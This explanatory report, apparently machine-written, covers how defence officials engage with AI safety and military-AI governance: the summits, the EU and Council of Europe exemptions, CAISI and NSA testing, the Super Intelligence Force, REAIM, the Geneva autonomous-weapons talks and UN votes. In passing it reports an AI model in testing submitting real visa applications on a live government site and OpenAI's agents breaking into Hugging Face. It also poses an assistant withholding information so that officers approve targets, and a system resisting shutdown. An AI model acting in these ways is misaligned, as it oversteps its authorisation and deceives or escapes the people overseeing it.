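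### What they could gain

The Pentagon needs engineers, and many engineers worry about how it will use their work. As Hegseth's deadline approached, a growing number of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Amodei's stand, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon has been working with the government's personnel office on recruiting drives called Tech Force and War Force. Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions* describes War Force as an effort to attract high-end engineering talent.

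Talking to critics has helped with this before. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after employee protests in 2018. Neuberger credits the "listening tour" that followed with building trust and producing the Pentagon's first principles for responsible AI. David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist whose university hosted one of the sessions, told Undark that defence officials had been open about how much they didn't know. Hegseth seems to expect speed and a sense of mission to attract engineers without that kind of reassurance, and he may be right about the engineers he wants most.

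Allies are another audience. An ally whose pilots will fly beside American drones has good reason to ask how the Americans test them. Danks told Undark that a reputation for sound technology matters because it makes people abroad "respect us and listen to us and trust us". The present administration doesn't seem to value such reassurance much, since it declined to endorse the text of the 2026 REAIM summit on military AI.

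Money could also encourage officials to speak, but mostly about adversaries' AI rather than their own. In a September keynote speech, Meink argued for modernising the Air Force to meet AI-enabled threats. His plans include at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft and 500 cheaper uncrewed planes by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*. A secretary defending that budget has reason to emphasise the danger from the enemy and not the unreliability of his own drones. The much smaller offices that test AI have the opposite incentive, because every publicised failure is an argument for more testers.

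Preventing accidents is the benefit that would matter most to AI safety researchers, but it gives an individual officer the least reason to speak. If she explains in public how a model failed, engineers in other services, companies and countries may avoid the same failure. She won't get credit because nobody will know which accidents she prevented, but her own service will know that she caused the bad publicity.

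## Why do governments send civilian ministries to AI safety summits and leave military AI out?

Governments attend most large public meetings on AI safety, but the organising ministries deal with science, technology or foreign affairs. They have mostly left military AI out because the bodies that write AI rules have little legal power over defence, and because countries that disagree about weapons can still agree about commercial models. Security agencies take part in other ways, mostly in private. They help test new models at the AI safety institutes, and since October 2026 the head of American intelligence has led a White House task force on AI, with a senior Pentagon official as a vice chair.

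### Who came to the four summits

The UK's science ministry, prime minister's office and Foreign Office issued the press release that announced the Bletchley summit, *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023). The Ministry of Defence was not among them. The prime minister chose Matt Clifford, who co-founded an investment firm, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, to bring countries and experts together, according to Computer Weekly's *Bletchley Park to host UK government AI safety summit* (2023).

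The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the host but no ministries or individuals, so it doesn't show whether any defence officials attended. The best-known delegates were civilians, including Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, from China.

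The defence industry was on the Bletchley attendance list. The companies included Helsing, the German developer of military AI; Palantir, an American data company that sells to armed forces; and Scale AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Scale AI's Defense Llama, a tool for military command, among systems that developers had demonstrated by 2024. The AI Now Institute, which wants AI weapons at the centre of the safety debate, also attended. NATO was not among the seven multilateral organisations. The identifiable attendees who knew about military AI came as suppliers, analysts and critics.

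The British government limited the summit to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for a wider scope weeks before the event, while CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* credited the government with defining its subject precisely. The definition depends on the type of technology, not on who uses it or how much harm it could do, so it covers a frontier model that an army uses to plan operations but not the specialised software that guides a missile.

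South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, and their science ministers chaired the ministerial session. Participants promised to build a network of AI safety institutes. A month later, Megivern, a contributing fellow at the think tank Defense Priorities, complained that the participants had not discussed military uses of AI.

According to the British trade body techUK, the Paris summit of February 2025 had separate tracks on jobs, trustworthy AI, public-interest uses, culture and innovation, and global AI governance. None was about defence. France issued a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons around the time of the summit. Britain refused to sign the summit's main statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. A government that sends civilians can therefore still object when a summit neglects security.

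India's electronics and information technology ministry organised the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. The summit's working groups covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and trustworthy AI, and none covered defence. These facts do not show who was in the delegations.

### The exemptions in writing

Most of the main international texts on AI also have a military exemption, which is a clause or decision that excludes military or defence uses from a law, treaty, summit or report.

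| Text | What it leaves out | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2 | AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The same system when somebody sells or uses it for civilian purposes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, Article 3 | All "matters relating to national defence" | Some national security work, if a country chooses to apply the treaty to it |
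| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Everything outside the "non-military domain" | Civilian uses of models that armies may also use |
| *International AI Safety Report* | AI that is not general-purpose, which includes most weapons software | Misuse of general-purpose models, for example to make biological weapons |

The word "exclusively" narrows the military exemption in the EU law. Suppose a company makes a program that recognises ships in satellite images. If it sells the program only to navies, the Act does not apply, even though the company is private. If it also sells the program to port authorities, it must make the program comply with the Act. The navy's own use remains exempt. If the navy then lends the program to the police to catch smugglers, the police must follow the Act.

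The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence completely. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, such as the work of intelligence agencies, but those activities must still comply with international law.

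The *International AI Safety Report* also leaves out much of military AI, because it covers only general-purpose systems. Its scope includes a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a virus, but not a model that only identifies tanks.

A military exemption limits what a text covers, and none of these texts prevents a defence official from attending a meeting or giving a speech. But ministries usually send the people whose work a negotiation will affect, and a defence ministry that faces no new duties under a text has little reason to commit staff time to it.

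### Why the drafters left defence out

The EU can pass laws only where its member states have given it the power. Its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act's preamble cites that provision as a reason for excluding military AI. The preamble also gives a second reason, that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This is easier to dispute because it is a judgement about which law works best. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that no binding standards govern how countries design, validate or deploy military AI. Existing international law limits what an army may do with a weapon, but it does not specify how long engineers must spend testing a targeting model.

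The Council of Europe had even less choice about leaving military AI out. Its 1949 statute places national defence outside the organisation's work, so a treaty on military AI would have fallen outside its remit.

Governments also want to keep control of their armed forces. If a general AI law covered weapons, civilian regulators might need to inspect test results that a defence ministry keeps secret even from its allies. Even a government that strongly supports AI regulation could object to such inspections.

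The main obstacle at a summit is the need for agreement. Darren Jones, a Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons business committee, explained the problem before the Bletchley summit in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023). He saw little hope of global consensus on military AI, because UN talks on autonomous weapons had stalled and Britain had at times blocked them. He thought China should attend the summit, but expected military AI to be off the agenda if it did. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States.

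Diplomats can also cite the separate forums for military AI as a reason to leave it out of safety summits. The UN has hosted talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and the REAIM summits on military AI began in 2023. The limited results of these forums weaken that argument. Simmons-Edler and colleagues judge that attempts to define AI weapons at the UN, in Track 2 talks and at REAIM have struggled to produce useful standards.

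### Does the omission matter?

Megivern called military AI "the elephant in the room" at the Seoul summit. Her example was Lavender, an AI system Israel has used in its Gaza offensive. She thought Lavender blurred the line between human and machine decision-makers. Israel was invited to the Bletchley summit, but nothing on the agenda there or in Seoul would have required it to discuss Lavender.

She concluded that efforts on AI safety would be ineffective unless leaders also regulated military AI. That goes too far, because a rule that stops a commercial model from helping someone make a pathogen is useful whether or not armies regulate their targeting software. But her criticism is fair against any government that presents these summits as dealing with the dangers of AI in general, since the summit documents contain a good deal about chatbots and very little about the systems that already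 help to choose whom to kill.

The separation also keeps AI researchers away from military questions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, including Paul Lushenko of the Army War College, write that defence officials led the early attempts to regulate military AI with little technical advice from scientists. Armed forces around the world have said they lack the AI expertise to update their own rules. For example, a targeting model trained on pictures of forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of failure for years, but they seldom take part when an army decides how to test for it.

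Their proposal would apply closer oversight to any military system that meets two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as drifting after deployment or failing in unfamiliar surroundings. It must also contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if a person makes the final choice. A planning assistant that only recommends targets would therefore qualify, although many definitions of autonomous weapons exclude it. Whether a system qualifies depends on how it behaves, regardless of what officials call it. The proposal could not override the EU's exemption, but a defence ministry could adopt it voluntarily.

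Defenders of the exemptions reply that including military AI would have prevented any agreement. This can't be tested, but the available evidence supports it. The United States and China signed a declaration on frontier AI at the Bletchley summit, about ten weeks after Britain announced the date, while years of UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced no treaty. Exempting defence also removed one reason for national governments to oppose the EU's AI law.

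This reply justifies leaving weapons out of the text, but not keeping defence officials away. A scientist from a defence laboratory could describe how her team tests a model for reliability without negotiating about any weapon. An organiser might reasonably worry that Chinese delegates would be less open with Pentagon officials in the room, but that worry applies much less to a workshop among allies.

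### Security agencies inside the AI safety institutes

British intelligence has had a role in the government's AI testing from the start. The AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce in the science ministry, with an advisory board that included a deputy national security adviser, AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. British defence scientists can therefore contribute to AI safety, but the results reach the public under a civilian body's name.

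The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can test for capabilities the safeguards might hide. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose founding members in 2024 included the Pentagon's AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA).

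The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. To check whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know what would be useful, and that knowledge is secret. A civilian institute can't do such a test alone, because most people with the necessary clearances and experience work for defence, energy or intelligence agencies.

CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In June they also told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect. The order was a win for officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, who wanted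 security to count for more in testing. A White House memo issued the same week mentioned security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats.

Some administration officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing by anyone could delay new models.

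The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, took a key role in the new voluntary testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The deputy director discussed AI testing on the record, which serving defence officials rarely do, but his remarks gave outsiders little to check.

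As a civilian agency, CAISI had been able to share findings with the public and with other researchers. Analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. Some of the secrecy is defensible, since a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into computers would interest criminals as well as researchers. But in this case the growing influence of defence officials came with less public information, which matters for anyone who wants more of them in AI safety.

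### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The task force deals with AI in general, but Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has told the executive branch to use it in official documents. Clayton had been intelligence director for two months and had spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

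According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, three other officials lead the force with him: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four is a serving military officer. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump promised the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

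The force soon had a case to deal with when Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had found a real government form on a State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy, but the copy failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. The harm was trivial, but the model had acted on a live government system without anyone telling it to, a small example of what AI safety researchers fear.

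The force's leaders responded that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They held their first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave them 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. They also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The third seems to include loss of control, the subject that defence officials most often avoid. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

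Michael's task is to build the system through which AI companies will warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar incidents. Five weeks earlier he had publicly dismissed the "doom loop" of predictions about extinction, but an official can think extinction far-fetched and still want to know when a model breaks into a website. His dispute with Anthropic is a bigger difficulty, because the company will have to report its failures through a system designed by someone who calls it a supply chain risk. Its lawyers may reasonably wonder how the Pentagon would use a candid report. Despite the dispute, Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government.

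The day after the meeting, the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents while companies train their models. Clayton took a harder line in a television interview on 17 October, saying of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes the remark and says his task force was considering mandatory reporting. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI and will be the department's main contact with Clayton's, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

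By 12 November the emphasis had moved from threats to incentives. At a White House meeting that day, officials urged government agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, hoping companies would report more incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relayed this from Bloomberg, whose source was an official who spoke anonymously because the meeting was closed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents.

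Members of the force met on 3 December with six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. Each also agreed to announce by then how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

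An intelligence chief and a Pentagon official are now helping to set dates for work on keeping AI under control, which would have been hard to imagine at Bletchley. They mostly work in closed meetings, and the commitments they have announced apply to the companies' models, not to those the armed forces build for themselves.

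## Which official meetings on military AI include defence ministries?

Defence ministers and officials attend the REAIM summits on military AI, and some countries bring military advisers to the UN's talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but diplomats still do most of the talking. These meetings deal mainly with human control over weapons and the laws of war, and very little with general-purpose AI that escapes its operators' control. Almost nothing agreed at them is legally binding. The United States backed several of these efforts until 2024. Since then it has voted against UN resolutions on military AI, declined to endorse the latest REAIM text and stayed away from the UN's first meeting devoted to the subject.

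| Forum | Who usually speaks for governments | How it decides | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | Defence and foreign ministries | Each country chooses whether to endorse a non-binding text | 45 countries listed as endorsing the 2026 text |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Disarmament diplomats, some with military or legal advisers | Consensus, so any country can block | Two more years to draft an agreement |
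| UN General Assembly | Diplomats | Majority vote on non-binding resolutions | A call in October 2026 to negotiate on autonomous weapons |
| US-led Political Declaration | Foreign ministries, on behalf of their armed forces | Each country chooses whether to endorse | Unclear under the Trump administration |
| UN Security Council | Foreign ministers and ambassadors | Its sessions on AI have mostly been debates | AI executives' briefing in September 2026 |

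### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Hague hosted the first in 2023 and Seoul the second in 2024. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, several months later than planned. Companies, academics and campaigners attend along with governments.

More than 50 countries endorsed the 2023 "Call to Action" and more than 60 endorsed the 2024 "Blueprint for Action", according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the new "Pathways to Action" when the summit closed. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45, so press reports from the closing day understate the final support.

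The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the Spanish list, but three other nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, endorsed the text. Among countries near Russia, Finland, Norway and Ukraine endorsed it, while Poland and the Baltic states are missing, so their absence may not reflect a general wariness in the region about limits on military AI.

Accounts differ on whether China has ever endorsed a REAIM text. RSIS says China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 text, and that the United States endorsed the 2024 text but China did not. A Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), says about 60 countries "excluding China" backed a blueprint at the two earlier summits. RSIS is probably right, because Reuters treats the two texts as one and its description fits only the 2024 text.

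The 2026 text contains 20 principles. Countries that endorse it affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and support clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for the people who operate military AI. They also commit to sharing information about how they oversee military AI at home, but only "where consistent with national security", so a defence ministry could probably comply by publishing very little.

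#### Who went and why some didn't sign

Defence ministers had some part in the summit. According to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026), Kenya's defence secretary, Soipan Tuya, met the institute's director on the sidelines. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, discussed the declaration with Reuters.

Li Chijiang, a diplomat and deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces the ministry's account of his speech. Li said that weapons must always remain under human control and that countries should abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage". He also said China would keep adopting AI in its armed forces. His delegation may have included officers, but the published position came from the foreign ministry. Neither Reuters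 nor RSIS names the head of the American delegation.

Foreign ministries probably lead because negotiating international texts is their job. Diplomats are also a safe choice for governments because they usually know less than engineers about how a weapon works, and so are less likely to reveal it. For the same reason, they are poor sources for researchers who want to know how an army tests its targeting software.

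Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the fear in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

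Brekelmans described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma". Countries might be safer if they all limited military AI, but each fears being the only one to do so. He thought Russia and China's speed made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly. His country endorsed the text despite facing this dilemma.

Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, suggested reasons for the two largest absences. He wrote that the United States wanted to protect its technological lead and its freedom to deploy AI quickly, while China found phrases such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would preserve the advantage of countries that started earlier. These are a journalist's interpretations, and his view of American motives comes from a rival country's press. He also pointed out that outsiders can't easily check whether either country's army is keeping its promises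 about secret software.

#### What the countries left out

The 2023 summit set up a commission of experts, which published its report in September 2025. The countries in A Coruña adopted two of the report's five core recommendations: to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to have national policies that guarantee human responsibility at every stage of a system's life.

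They left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want others to set conditions on their arsenals. They also left out a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, probably because both would cost money. The network might have mattered most to AI safety researchers, since defence officials have often written rules for military AI with little technical advice.

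Some of the discussion closest to AI safety took place in private. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office met company representatives under the Chatham House rule before launching voluntary guidelines for firms that supply military AI. They discussed misuse of the technology and "assurance gaps", or missing evidence that a system works as its maker claims. Microsoft and Hitachi America were among the companies that helped with the guidelines.

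The summit ended without a plan for another. RSIS thinks a fourth one should stop producing documents and concentrate on putting safeguards into practice.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks concern weapons that, once a person activates them, select and attack targets detected by their sensors without further human approval. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Many military drones don't qualify because a remote pilot makes the targeting decisions. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

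The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A "group of governmental experts" has led the work since 2017. Each government chooses its own experts. Disarmament ambassadors usually lead the delegations, and the larger ones often include military lawyers or defence officials. Defence ministries can therefore influence a country's position without appearing in the press coverage.

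Most of the disputes over the group's draft are about which weapons an agreement would cover, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI.

China, Israel, Russia and the United States want the definition of autonomous weapons to cover only "lethal" ones. Most countries would delete the word, because an army could claim that a drone built to destroy equipment, such as unstaffed radar stations, isn't lethal even if it sometimes kills a technician. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed keeping the word and adding that a weapon is still covered even if it can be used without killing anyone.

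Governments also disagree about which tasks a weapon must perform by itself to meet the definition. India, Japan and Singapore would include only weapons that identify possible targets, select one and attack it, because a looser definition might cover ordinary guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others reply that selecting a target already involves identifying it, and that adding identification as a separate condition could exclude too many weapons.

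Delegations agree more on human control. Most accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which means the amount of control depends on the circumstances. A commander might let a ship's gun fire automatically at incoming missiles on the open sea, but keep much closer control of the same gun near a fishing fleet.

The remaining dispute is whether the law already requires this control. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross say it does. The United States regards human control and judgement as useful guidance for obeying the law but not a legal duty. In its view, an officer who leaves more of the decision to a machine breaks no rule if the attack itself is lawful.

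#### The decision of November 2026

In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News. They left the question of whether an eventual agreement would be binding to the treaty's review conference in November, where Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules.

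The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November by giving the experts two years to "elaborate" an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result, Russia most of all, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots but no firm commitment to rein them in*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said diplomats are "very slow".

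Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions have merit, because the experts could discuss only the "elements" of an agreement from 2024 to 2026 and can now draft one, but the countries that most want to build these weapons can block the draft in 2028 as easily as they blocked negotiations this year.

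Governments that lose patience could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would be stricter, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the earlier two and would probably not join this one.

### Votes in the General Assembly

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI. No single country can block such a resolution, but governments don't have to follow it.

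| Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The United States voted against all three, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea. A year earlier, the United States had supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's objection that the text on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The immediate effect of that resolution was a three-day discussion.

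The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI, in wording reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The UN recorded nine votes against, including those of Britain and France. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either voted against or abstained. A government may accept the principle and still refuse to let the Assembly make demands about its arsenal, so the vote doesn't prove that any of these states wants machines to launch missiles. Two months later, Britain and France endorsed the REAIM text, which left the subject out.

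Diplomats also speak for defence at these meetings. The Dutch disarmament mission told the UN General Assembly's security committee that the Netherlands and South Korea would continue their work on military AI, according to the Dutch government's *UNGA 1C80*.

In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross cited that figure a month later when it criticised the Geneva outcome, which was two more years of talks. Supporters of negotiations would have easily won a majority vote, but the Geneva decision required consensus.

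#### The June 2026 meeting

The discussion that the Americans voted against took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It drew on a 2025 report in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres collected opinions on military AI. Only 31 member states contributed to that report, compared with 73 submissions for his earlier report on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more developed positions on weapons than on other military uses of AI, such as planning and intelligence.

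Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend. Participants discussed systems including Maven, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran that spring. Had the United States attended, it could have explained how people checked Maven's suggestions.

Many participants feared that such systems speed up decisions so much that commanders can't think, and that errors could then kill civilians or escalate a war. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. Russia rejected anything binding. South Korea's ambassador suggested using the following months to prepare further steps for the Assembly's autumn session, but it isn't clear whether the Assembly has agreed to any.

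### The American declaration

The United States used to promote its own rules. In November 2023 the State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that other governments could endorse. It calls for armed forces to test their AI and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, among other commitments. This is close to what AI safety researchers want, though the shutdown commitment assumes that the system will not prevent its own shutdown.

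According to Bruun and colleagues, Guterres's report lists the declaration alongside REAIM and calls such initiatives useful, but also records the view that efforts outside the UN could fragment the debate. The Trump administration's recent votes suggest it has little enthusiasm for such texts, including this American-written declaration.

### The Security Council

The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, where China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse". The United States convened the second in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Members have also held informal meetings on subjects such as AI and hate speech, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

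South Korea held the third formal meeting on 24 September 2025. Participants discussed misuse and loss of human control, but the meeting was not intended to produce decisions. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced the REAIM commission's report at the meeting, according to HCSS (2025), the Dutch research centre that ran the commission's secretariat.

AI safety was much more prominent on 23 September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Altman warned of AI making decisions that people could no longer understand or control. He argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important choices alone. Amodei said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He asked for agreements not to use AI to develop biological weapons,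 common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

The Council also heard from Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that July. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

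The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the session and called for an international framework. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger rules and emergency procedures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise. Press reports name no defence minister or officer among the speakers.

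The Council also has few ways to follow up on what it hears. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) found that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and no consistent way to consider AI when it discusses particular conflicts. The study recommends adapting existing tools, for example by holding regular briefings, because the permanent members don't agree enough to create a new body. According to the study, those members will probably resist regulation of the military AI they are developing. Using AI in peacekeeping is less contentious, and the Council held an informal dialogue on practical peacekeeping uses three weeks before the executives came.

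### Where these meetings overlap with AI safety

"Human control" means different things in the debates on autonomous weapons and AI safety. Delegates in Geneva want a person to make enough of the decisions about an attack that it is lawful and someone can be held responsible for it. AI safety researchers want people to be able to stop or correct a system whose aims have diverged from theirs. No weapon was involved when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied.

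A military system that satisfies the diplomats can also still worry the researchers. For example, an officer might personally approve every target that an AI assistant recommends, so a court could hold her responsible. But if the assistant has learned to leave out information that makes officers refuse, she has much less control over the targeting decisions than she thinks.

The two concerns are closest in nuclear command. Nearly all the American officials and experts who answered the Institute for Security and Technology's anonymous survey agree with diplomats who want humans to make every launch decision. But a president with sole authority to launch may still act on a false warning. Klare reports that experts, including former military officials, fear corrupted data could mislead AI in nuclear command systems and cause a hasty launch. Having a human make the decision doesn't remove that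 danger if most of their information comes from a machine.

Testing is a more practical place to start because engineers can compare methods without a treaty. The REAIM countries support robust testing, and Amodei asked the Security Council for common standards. The countries' systems differ from Amodei's, but testers of both need evidence that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. The REAIM text doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so a defence ministry can endorse it and keep its existing tests.

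Campaigners move between these debates more easily than officials do. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, also criticised the November result in Geneva, complaining that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". Institutions have mostly kept military and civilian AI apart, but Bruun and colleagues note that in October 2025 the European Union included defence among 11 sectors where it wants to speed up the use of AI. The EU has therefore begun to combine the two in its industrial policy, though not in the AI Act.

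## Which bilateral and unofficial dialogues have brought officials and AI researchers together?

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI several times since 2024. Diplomats and economic officials ran the talks, and the published accounts name no defence ministry among the participants and barely mention AI researchers. Unofficial dialogues and events run by AI safety organisations bring researchers into closer contact with people who work in security, often through former government officials.

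| US–China talks | Who led on AI | Link to the armed forces | What they agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | No defence body named | Nothing concrete | A gap of more than two years |
| Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | The two presidents | Both commanded armed forces | Humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons | A broader spoken version in 2026 |
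| Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents; the US treasury secretary explained the plan | The US defence secretary was on the trip | To hold a dialogue between governments | Talks in New York |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | US treasury secretary; Chinese vice-premier | No defence body named | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | A further round set for 27 November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The two presidents | No defence body named | Humans must take part in military decisions, on the American account | No published rules |

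### Geneva, 2024

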